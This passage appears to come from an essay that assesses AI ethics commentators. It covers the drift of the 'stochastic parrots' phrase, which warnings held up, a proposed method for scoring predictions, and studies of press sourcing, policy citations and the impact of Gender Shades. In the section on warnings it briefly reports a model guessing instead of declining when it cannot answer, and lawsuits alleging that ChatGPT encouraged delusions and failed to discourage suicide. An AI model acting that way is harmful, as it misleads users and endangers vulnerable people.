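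Bender also makes recommendations. In the February 2026 lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender, 2026), Bender urged humanities scholars to resist calls to use AI in their teaching and research. In an August post, Bender (2026) rejected an "uncomfortable middle ground" in favour of firm resistance. Gebru takes a similar position in the November podcast episode *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026) and says that AI data centres aren't really necessary.

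A mathematical proof cannot refute a recommendation. Someone can accept everything AI has achieved and still oppose it because of how companies treat the workers who label its data. However, people who oppose AI because they think it doesn't work will need a different reason to oppose it when it works.

### How the phrase drifted

Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches together pieces of text it has seen, based on how likely they are to occur together and "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means involving chance. Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, predicted that the controversy around their paper would make it very widely read. The phrase spread even further than the paper. In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender's list of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*,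 includes a 2024 Wall Street Journal headline that calls the phrase "A Name for AI".

Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, tried to correct this in 2026. Bender told IEEE Spectrum that the phrase was never a label for all AI and was not an insult, according to Ainauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*. Mitchell, who had used a joke name on the paper, says in her post *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026) that the phrase was meant to expose a mistake in logic, in which people associate fluent language with intelligence and conclude that a fluent machine must be intelligent.

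Inferring intelligence from fluent sentences is a common mistake. But people who call AI intelligent in 2026 can also point to problems it has solved, and pointing out the mistake does not address that evidence.

Bender and Mitchell are right about what the paper covers, but Bender, like journalists and rivals, has stretched the phrase "stochastic parrot". In November 2024 she gave a public lecture called *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, in which she applied the phrase to chatbots. By then developers were also training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, so chatbots no longer fitted the paper's definition of a language model very well. Gyges argues that if the phrase covers only systems that learn by predicting text, it excludes today's leading models, but if it covers those models too, the 2020 argument no longer supports it.

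One could reply that ratings only change which words the system is likely to produce. Salvaggio (2026) takes roughly this view in *🎯🦜*, a sympathetic line-by-line reading of the definition. For Salvaggio, a chatbot that looks up a train's position is still only responding to more text. But Salvaggio finds it hard to accept the definition's claim that the text is not based on any model of the reader's state of mind, because an entire industry now adjusts chatbots to suit an imagined reader.

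Salvaggio uses "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability. In the original paper, Bender and colleagues also suggest that one way to tell whether a text expresses a real intent is to ask whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the text's truth. This part of the idea does not depend on what AI can do. We can use it to decide whom to blame when an answer is wrong, but not to predict how often answers will be wrong, since a pocket calculator gives correct sums without being accountable to anyone.

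Gyges also thinks the phrase harms AI ethics. People who believe that language models are useless won't worry about what a government could do with them, such as monitoring ethnic minorities in their own languages. They also lose the trust of anyone who has found a chatbot helpful. This criticism is fair to people who use the phrase to mean "useless", but less fair to the paper, which describes harms that are only possible if language models can write well. Gyges's first example of a harm that exists because the models work is students having chatbots write their essays, and Bender and colleagues had already warned about automatic term papers in 2021. They also worried that extremists could use GPT-3 to fill message boards with convincing recruits.

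### Warnings that held up

Commentators were right about several things that many developers were slow to take seriously. One was that language models learn social associations from text, which they still do. Most of the models in Abdullah X's study of Chilean surnames linked elite names with high status, but the name hardly affected how most of them scored applicants. The warning that models absorb bias has therefore held up better than the assumption that this bias will carry over into decisions.

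Models also still invent facts and state them fluently, as the false references in research papers show. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of declining to answer. The month before, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, the firm reported a figure of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Such a large difference suggests that developers can do a lot about the problem.

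The evidence of harm to users is more serious and less settled. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. The allegations fit Bender and colleagues' warning that people treat a machine's words as if somebody meant them, though they wrote mainly about text that spreads in public and did not describe someone confiding in a chatbot for months.

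Commentators can easily be too generous when they match events to old warnings. In *Stochastic Parrots Day*, DAIR, Gebru's research institute, announced in 2023 that many of the harms in the paper had occurred. It mentioned the exploitation of workers who filter hateful content and an engineer who claimed that chatbots were sentient. The engineer is a very good example of a misled reader. The treatment of the workers is a serious wrong, but it does not confirm any of the paper's four main claims.

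### How to test commentators fairly

Critics remember "Three plus five equals", and admirers remember the warning about misled readers. Examples like these are weak evidence of how reliable a commentator is. Suppose one commentator was right about 150 of 200 checkable claims, and another was right about 50 of 200. An admirer could list 20 impressive successes for either, and a critic could list 20 embarrassing failures. A random sample of 40 claims from each would contain, on average, 30 correct claims from the first commentator and 10 from the second.

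Nobody seems to have done this for AI ethics. A fair test could work as follows:

1. Choose the commentators, the period and the sources before looking at what anyone said.
2. Collect every dated claim about what AI can do, or will be able to do, and draw a random sample.
3. Write down what would make each claim true or false, and by what date.
4. Remove the names and have at least two people score each claim as right, wrong or too vague to judge.
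5. Do the same for other groups, such as company executives, AI safety researchers and technology journalists.

Bender's *Media* lists interviews and opinion articles, but the list is complete only up to November 2020 and selective after that. A sample from it would partly reflect which appearances Bender wanted people to see. Searching newspaper archives and podcast transcripts would give a better sample.

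Many claims would also be hard to score. In a lecture on medicine, Bender asked when, if ever, machine-written text is safe, appropriate and desirable, and tested sample uses against a set of criteria. The answer depends partly on facts about how often the text is wrong and whether doctors notice, and partly on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which scorers should leave out. In December 2025 the Japanese edition of WIRED ran an article by Hanna and Bender with the headline claim that productivity gains from AI would prove an illusion. Scorers would have to choose a measure of productivity and a deadline, and check that the article itself makes the claim, because editors often write headlines. The call for firm resistance would not be in the sample because it is a recommendation.

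If a large share of a group's claims were too vague to judge, that would also be worth reporting, because leaving it out would make the people with the vaguest claims look the most reliable.

Comparison with other groups is essential because everyone who talks about AI gets some things wrong. If AI ethics commentators were right 60 per cent of the time, that would be a poor result if technology journalists were right 80 per cent of the time, but a good one if they were right 40 per cent of the time. Debates are especially useful because both sides answer the same question on the same day. In the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks*, for example, Bender debated whether chatbots understand with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who had led a paper reporting "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. Scorers could check each speaker's factual claims in the recording, excluding those that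 depend on what "understand" means.

*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, by Marcus and Davis, is a good model for claims about what a particular system gets wrong. It gives the results of all 157 tests that a colleague ran for them in August 2020, after OpenAI had refused them access. Anyone can put the same questions to a newer system and see which failures remain. The questions came from two sceptics looking for weaknesses, so the results are a poor guide to how often GPT-3 failed in general. But because the list is complete and dated, readers don't have to rely on the failures that Marcus and Davis, or their critics, happen to remember.

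The scorers should also account for how difficult each claim was, because a commentator who makes only safe predictions, such as "AI will still make mistakes next year", will have an excellent record. One remedy is to compare each group's predictions with those of a simple rule, such as "whatever AI almost managed this year, it will manage within two years". A commentator who can't beat that rule isn't worth listening to about what AI will be able to do, but may still be worth listening to about what is right and wrong.

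## Who is quoted in the news and what policy documents cite

Most people hear from an AI ethics researcher only if a journalist quotes one. Officials similarly choose which research to rely on. If journalists and officials tend to pick the weaker work, the field will look worse to the public than it is, and policy will rest on poor evidence.

"Influence" can mean at least three things here:

- Being quoted: a journalist reports what a researcher says.
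- Being cited: a government, international body or think tank refers to the research in a document.
- Changing a decision: someone acts differently from how they would have acted without the research.

Quotations and citations are fairly easy to count, but it is much harder to establish whether research changed a decision, because we have to know what would have happened otherwise. A law professor might criticise a police camera system on the evening news, and a parliamentary report might cite her article, while the police keep the system. The police might also drop the system after reading her article, even if nobody quotes or cites her.

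### Whom journalists quote

The best-known count of sources in AI news is *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen, Nielsen and a colleague for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. It covers eight months of reporting on AI in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Of the sources, 33 per cent came from industry and 17 per cent were academics.

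Later studies differ on how far industry is ahead. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, identified 1,247 people whom ten German newspapers quoted on language models between November 2022 and April 2024. Of these, 375 came from business and 372 from science. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) found that journalists themselves made 63 per cent of the arguments about AI in Swiss, German, British and American newspapers. In contrast, *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67 per cent of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles worked in commercial technology.

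| | Coverage | Industry | Academics or scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | UK, 2018 | 33% | 17% |
| Zai and colleagues, leaving out journalists | Four countries, 2020–2022 | 36% | 31% |
| Lüders and colleagues | Germany, 2022–2024 | 30% | 30% |
| Barakat | New York Times, January–March 2024 | 67% | No separate figure |

The New York Times figure may be so high because the largest AI companies are American and the paper reports on them as businesses. Barakat doesn't say how many articles or people the sample contained, so it is hard to tell how much the figure might vary from one quarter to the next.

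The share attributed to politicians also depends on the method of counting. Zai and colleagues used trained readers to analyse the articles, then repeated the analysis with software. The readers attributed 3 per cent of the arguments to politicians. The software, which looked for names that were the subject of a sentence, attributed 33 per cent of the voices to them. In a sentence such as "The president visited a chip factory", a politician is the subject but makes no argument.

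The largest study also has this problem. García-García, Chaqués-Bonafont and Fernández-i-Marín (2026), in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Echoes of influence’*, used a language model to list the organisations that appear in 37,954 articles from eight leading newspapers in Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States. Companies and business associations appear in 89 per cent of the articles, universities and research institutes in 50 per cent, non-governmental organisations in 32 per cent and trade unions in 4 per cent. But an organisation can appear in an article without being quoted. A report on a lawsuit against OpenAI has to mention OpenAI, even if it quotes only the plaintiffs.

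Frequent coverage can still be unfavourable. The model also rated the tone of each mention as positive, neutral or negative. All eight newspapers covered academic institutions more favourably than companies, and the average tone towards companies was slightly negative in The Guardian, The New York Times and The Washington Post.

García-García and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to compare the British and American papers with the Italian and Spanish ones. This kind of model runs the same calculation several times from different starting points, and the runs should agree. R-hat, the usual measure of their agreement, should be very close to 1 but reaches 1.41 here, so the comparison is unreliable. In the simple counts, which do not depend on the model, non-governmental organisations appear in 38 per cent of British articles but only 24 per cent of Italian ones, while academic institutions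 appear in nearly the same share of both (49 and 48 per cent).

The Hermes Center (2026), an Italian digital rights organisation, reports a "complete absence" in Italian newspapers of civil society voices that might offer more radical opinions. It says the newspapers also leave out people whom AI systems have harmed. This is compatible with the 24 per cent figure, because a newspaper can mention a charity without quoting it, and most charities are not radical. The Hermes Center is itself a civil society organisation, which is a reason to check its count but not to dismiss it.

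### The 300 most-cited AI researchers

A year after its first study, the Reuters Institute looked more closely at the academics in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019). Brennen and colleagues used Google Scholar to find the 150 most-cited AI researchers at universities in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. They then counted how often 114 news outlets had mentioned each of them between 1980 and September 2019.

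The ten most-mentioned researchers accounted for 77 per cent of mentions in Britain and 70 per cent in the United States, while more than half of the researchers in each country had none. The 49 people with industry ties, 16 per cent of the sample, received 64.8 per cent of the mentions but only 18.3 per cent of the academic citations.

Company ties are common among computer scientists, and these figures do not show that a tie causes coverage. It may, since companies have large press offices, and one journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. But companies also like to hire people who are already famous. Some mentions are also not quotations. If a professor leaves for Google and ten newspapers report it, the professor gains ten mentions without saying anything about AI.

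Journalists' habits probably explain some of the concentration. Reporters told the institute that they go back to people who answer quickly and speak well, and a few admitted reusing quotations from other articles or press releases. A researcher who appears in one article can be quoted in several more without giving another interview. In Germany, Lüders and colleagues found much less repetition. Only 17 per cent of the people they identified appeared more than once, and even Elon Musk accounted for less than 3 per cent of the total. But they counted everyone who spoke about language models over 17 months, rather than only top academics over four decades.

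Brennen and colleagues found no statistically significant relation between a researcher's citations and news mentions, which is the finding that bears most directly on rigour. Everyone in the sample was already among the most-cited researchers in the country, so journalists could still prefer eminent researchers to obscure ones while ignoring differences in rank among the eminent. Similarly, height may hardly predict how many points a professional basketball player scores, although it strongly affects who becomes a professional. Citations are also a poor measure of rigour, since people cite famous mistakes too.

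### How often ethicists speak

These 300 people are AI researchers, not ethicists. The sample included only people who had a university email address and listed AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks as a speciality. A philosopher whose profile listed only "ethics", or a lawyer who wrote about facial recognition, would not have qualified, however often newspapers quoted them. The sample did include a few people from other fields. Two of the twelve researchers with more than 30 mentions were philosophers.

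The study therefore cannot show how often reporters quote AI ethicists, whether a few ethicists dominate that coverage too, or whether those with company ties get more attention than those without.

Lüders and colleagues come closest to answering the first question. Of the people who showed some expertise, they classed about 41 per cent as "performative" experts, who build AI systems, 20 per cent as "epistemic" experts, who study how the systems work, and 25 per cent as "moral" experts, who assess the consequences for society. Moral experts were the most visible of the three from July to September 2023.

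Only 92 of the 182 moral experts were scientists, a category that includes scholars in the humanities. The rest included consumer advocates and writers, among them the novelist John Grisham. These scientists were about 7 per cent of everyone the newspapers quoted on language models. Academic ethicists were probably a smaller share, because an economist who talks about job losses could also count as a moral expert. One person did nearly all the sorting, and a second person's ratings agreed only moderately with the first's, so Lüders and colleagues regard the types as tentative.

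Ethical questions also get little space. Zai and colleagues divided the arguments in the articles they studied into six kinds, and those about right and wrong were the least common. The articles end in November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, so the share may have changed since. They also counted privacy worries and the misuse of AI under "progress", as arguments against it, and calls for regulation under "public accountability". Many AI ethicists would consider all of these part of their subject.

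When newspapers quote outsiders, they may present them differently from people who work in the industry. Barakat noticed that The New York Times called people from technology companies "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert", and usually cast academics and campaigners as sceptics. This is an interpretation of selected passages, not a count. If it is right, readers will mostly see ethicists objecting to something, and may conclude that this is all they do.

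### What counts as ethics news

*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises a count of the topics in news coverage of AI ethics. Daria Mehra of the analytics company Quid searched a year of world news for terms from a Harvard report on AI principles and found 3,661 articles, which software grouped by similar wording. Frameworks and guidelines made up 32 per cent of the articles, data privacy 14 per cent, facial recognition 13 per cent and biased algorithms 11 per cent.

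The second count, in Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), found 3,047 articles from 2020. Of these, 21 per cent were about guidance and frameworks, 20 per cent about research and education, and 20 per cent about facial recognition. The biggest stories included a European Commission white paper, Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru, the Vatican's plan for AI ethics and IBM's withdrawal from facial recognition.

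Guidelines, the part of AI ethics that critics most often call empty, were the largest topic in both counts. A newspaper reader could easily conclude that AI ethics is mainly lists of principles. In the first count, only about one article in nine was about biased algorithms, a central subject at FAccT, though many of the articles on facial recognition probably dealt with bias too. The two counts used different topic categories, so comparing them can't show whether interest in any topic rose or fell.

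There seems to be no later equivalent. The overview of responsible AI in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025) lists incidents, benchmarks, research and policy, but not the topics of ethics news. Allaham and colleagues' study of news about AI harms is more recent, but it leaves out ethics articles that mention no harm, such as reports on new guidelines.

An outlet's political leaning affects which topics it covers, though not always in the same way. In Britain in 2018, left-leaning outlets emphasised ethics and discrimination, while right-leaning ones emphasised economics and geopolitics. In the more recent American articles that Allaham and colleagues studied, discrimination came up more often in right-leaning outlets.

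### Citations in policy documents

Nobody seems to have counted how often policy documents cite papers from FAccT or AIES, or AI ethics research in general. The closest study, *A study of four types of citation pathways* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), covers AI as a whole. It uses a collection of nearly 10,000 policy documents on AI and more than 1.6 million citation links, and distinguishes direct from indirect influence. For example, if a ministry cites a think tank's report that cites a research article, the article may have influenced the ministry even though nobody there read it. Someone could get the missing count by searching such a collection for FAccT and AIES papers.

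Much of this research uses Overton, an index whose policy documents include publications by think tanks and campaign groups as well as governments (*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, 2026). A "policy citation" can therefore come from a report that no official has read.

Any future count of FAccT papers cited in policy documents will need a base rate for comparison. According to *Science cited in policy documents* (2024), policy documents had cited 3.9 per cent of 18 million publications from 2010 to 2019. At that rate, they would eventually cite about 13 of the 325 papers that FAccT accepted in 2026. A list of a dozen cited papers from one year would therefore show only that policy documents cite FAccT papers at about the average rate.

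The best evidence on the link between news and policy comes from outside AI ethics. *Societal and scientific impact of policy research* (Dorta-González, Rodríguez-Caro and Dorta-González, 2024) studied 124,778 articles from 434 journals with "policy" in their titles, on subjects such as health, education and trade. With an article's other features held constant, ten more mentions in news and blogs were associated with 1.8 more citations in policy documents in the Overton database. Academic citations had no significant effect in Overton and only a tiny one in a second database, Altmetric.

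The link with news is also weak. An article one standard deviation above average in news coverage was only about a tenth of a standard deviation above average in policy citations. The size of the link also depends on the database, since in Altmetric the same ten mentions went with only 0.4 more policy citations.

Dorta-González and colleagues describe news coverage as a spark that leads to later attention. That may be right, but reporters and officials could also be responding to the same events. During a pandemic, both will want research on closing schools, and a paper on the subject will collect news mentions and policy citations even if the coverage doesn't influence officials. To separate the two explanations, a university could issue press releases for a random half of 200 suitable papers and compare the policy citations of the two halves several years later.

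Even when a policy document genuinely cites research, the research may not have affected the policy, because an official may decide first and look for a supporting reference afterwards. Dorta-González and colleagues mention a study by Newson and colleagues of 86 policy documents on childhood obesity from New South Wales, which concluded that the citations in them were not enough to show that the research had affected policy.

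Research can also influence a law that never cites it. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia point out in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* that the draft of the EU's AI Act refers to datasheets and model cards. AI ethics researchers, including Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, proposed these standard forms for describing datasets and models. If a law names a practice without citing the paper that proposed it, a citation count will miss the connection.

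### Patents and code

In a study presented at AIES in 2024, Septiandri and colleagues looked for influence on technology instead of policy. They began with 174,705 papers from 2015 to 2022, used software to find those whose abstracts were most similar to a list of keywords such as fairness and privacy, and ended up with 1,747. They then checked which of these papers were cited in American patents and which had code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

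| Topic | Papers | Cited in a patent | With code on GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 557 | 27 (4.8%) | 264 (47%) |
| Privacy | 538 | 40 (7.4%) | 283 (53%) |
| Accountability | 318 | 9 (2.8%) | 132 (42%) |
| Explainability | 219 | 12 (5.5%) | 121 (55%) |
| Sustainability | 115 | 9 (7.8%) | 60 (52%) |

The researchers set the software to keep the most similar 1 per cent of the papers they started with, so the total of 1,747 does not estimate the size of the field. They had also added 57,754 papers to the collection because those papers came with code, so the figures for code are probably too high.

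Their comparison with the rest of AI is confusing. They report that 16.9 per cent of computer vision papers and 18.7 per cent of language processing papers reached patents or code, and say the rates for responsible AI are lower. But in their table, 42 to 55 per cent of the responsible AI papers on each topic reached code alone. The comparison can't be used until someone explains this discrepancy.

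The patent figures are more useful. The 27 fairness papers cited in patents averaged about 225 academic citations each, and the other 530 averaged about 34. So inventors, unlike the journalists in the Reuters Institute's sample, seem to pick work that academics also cite. But both kinds of citation build up with age, and a few very famous papers can raise an average a lot. Septiandri and colleagues estimate that a paper typically takes more than eight years to reach a patent, so it is too early to judge most of the field this way.

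A patent citation also doesn't show what the inventor took from the paper. The study by Strubell and colleagues, which contains the mistaken five-car estimate, is one of the sustainability papers highly cited in patents. The inventors may have used its sound measurements, repeated the wrong figure or cited it only in passing. Septiandri and colleagues considered sorting citations by purpose but found no reliable way to do it.

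### From Gender Shades to company decisions

Following a single paper can help show whether research changed a decision, which counting can't settle. The most promising case is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018 at the first conference in the FAccT series. They used photographs of members of parliament from six countries to test programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guess whether someone is a man or a woman.

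IBM's program was right 87.9 per cent of the time overall, Megvii's 90 per cent and Microsoft's 93.7 per cent, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*. But the programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, and the largest gap in error rates was about 34 percentage points.

The best evidence of an effect comes from a second test. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji retested the three companies' programs in August 2018 and found that they had improved significantly. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, and found that Amazon's had disparities similar to those in the original study. We would expect this pattern if public criticism had pushed the named companies to act. The comparison would be stronger if anyone had also tested Amazon and Kairos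 at the beginning, because we don't know whether they had been improving too.

HKS Spotlight, a collection of case studies, loosely describes a ninefold improvement in Microsoft's "accuracy" for darker-skinned women. The program was already right about 79 per cent of the time, so its accuracy could not have increased ninefold. The figure must refer to the error rate, which would have fallen from about 21 per cent to a little over 2 per cent.

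The larger claims concern police use of facial recognition. On 8 June 2020 IBM told Congress that it would stop offering the technology. Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year on 10 June, and Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell to police departments, according to New America's *Companies Are Halting Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (2020). Microsoft said its refusal would last until there was a federal law on the subject.

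*Privacy and racial justice*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, connects the decisions with the police killing of George Floyd that May and the protests that followed. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* also says IBM was reacting to the protests, but traces the process partly to *Gender Shades*.

The timing suggests that the protests were the immediate cause. The paper had been public for more than two years when three competitors acted within four days. More than 250 Microsoft employees had also just urged their chief executive to end contracts with the police, according to VentureBeat's *IBM walked away from facial recognition*. Megvii, which the paper had also criticised, was not among the three companies and faced much less pressure from American protesters.

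But the protests alone don't explain why the companies gave up this particular product. They could have donated money or stopped selling the police something else. By 2020, research and campaigning had made facial recognition a well-known example of racial bias. In May 2019, Buolamwini (2019) had cited both studies in testimony to a congressional committee and pointed members to the press coverage. It's plausible that the research influenced which product the companies dropped and the protests determined when they dropped it, but confirming this would require internal company records.

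The paper also supports only part of what IBM said. IBM's letter opposed mass surveillance and racial profiling, and a program that recognised everybody perfectly would be even better suited to both. *Gender Shades* measured errors in guessing a person's gender, while the police want to know who someone is. Large errors in the first task are a good reason to test the second, but they don't show how often the police will identify the wrong person.

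A less famous decision fits the research more closely. Microsoft later announced that it would retire its tool for guessing gender from faces, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Buolamwini founded the league, so it has an interest in the paper's reputation. The paper had tested gender guessing, but Microsoft stopped guessing emotions, age, smiles and hair at the same time. The paper had examined none of these, so Microsoft probably had broader reasons.

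There is less evidence for HKS Spotlight's claim that *Gender Shades* "helped pass" San Francisco's ban on facial recognition. Showing this would require evidence from the people who voted, for instance that members of the city's board changed their minds after hearing about the results. A quotation from the paper would not be enough, because someone who already supported the ban could also have quoted it.

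### Whether better work gets more attention

*Gender Shades*, a clearly defined test that others could repeat, received a lot of coverage. So did the rough guess that a ChatGPT query uses 3 watt-hours. These two examples show that both careful and careless work can get attention, but not which gets more.

No study seems to have rated AI ethics papers for rigour and then compared the ratings with news coverage or policy citations. Research on other subjects gives mixed hints. Dorta-González and colleagues cite a study of early reviews of COVID-19 evidence, in which a review's quality did not significantly affect whether policy documents cited it, though they cited only a few of the reviews. Dorta-González and colleagues also cite research on climate change in which the articles used in policy documents had more academic citations than the rest. This is a little more encouraging if citations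 partly reflect quality.

Some weak work can be expected to reach the news even if journalists have no preference for it, because small studies are more likely to produce extreme results by chance. Suppose that 20 teams test the same hiring program, whose true rejection rate is 5 percentage points higher for women than for men. Ten teams use 100 applications each and ten use 10,000. The small studies' results will vary much more, so one of them may well report a gap of 20 points, while the large ones will all report something close to 5. A reporter looking for the most striking result will choose a small study, and an editor who wants good news may choose another small one that found no gap.

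To test directly whether better papers get more attention, two people could rate a random sample of FAccT and AIES papers for clear concepts, sound methods and honest reporting, without knowing how much attention each paper had received. They could then compare the ratings with the number of news articles and policy documents that mention each paper, allowing for its topic, its age and whether a press office promoted it. The comparison with policy documents would need a lot of papers. At the usual rate of 3.9 per cent, only about 20 of the 526 papers that Birhane and colleagues surveyed would have a policy citation, too few to detect anything but a very large difference in quality.
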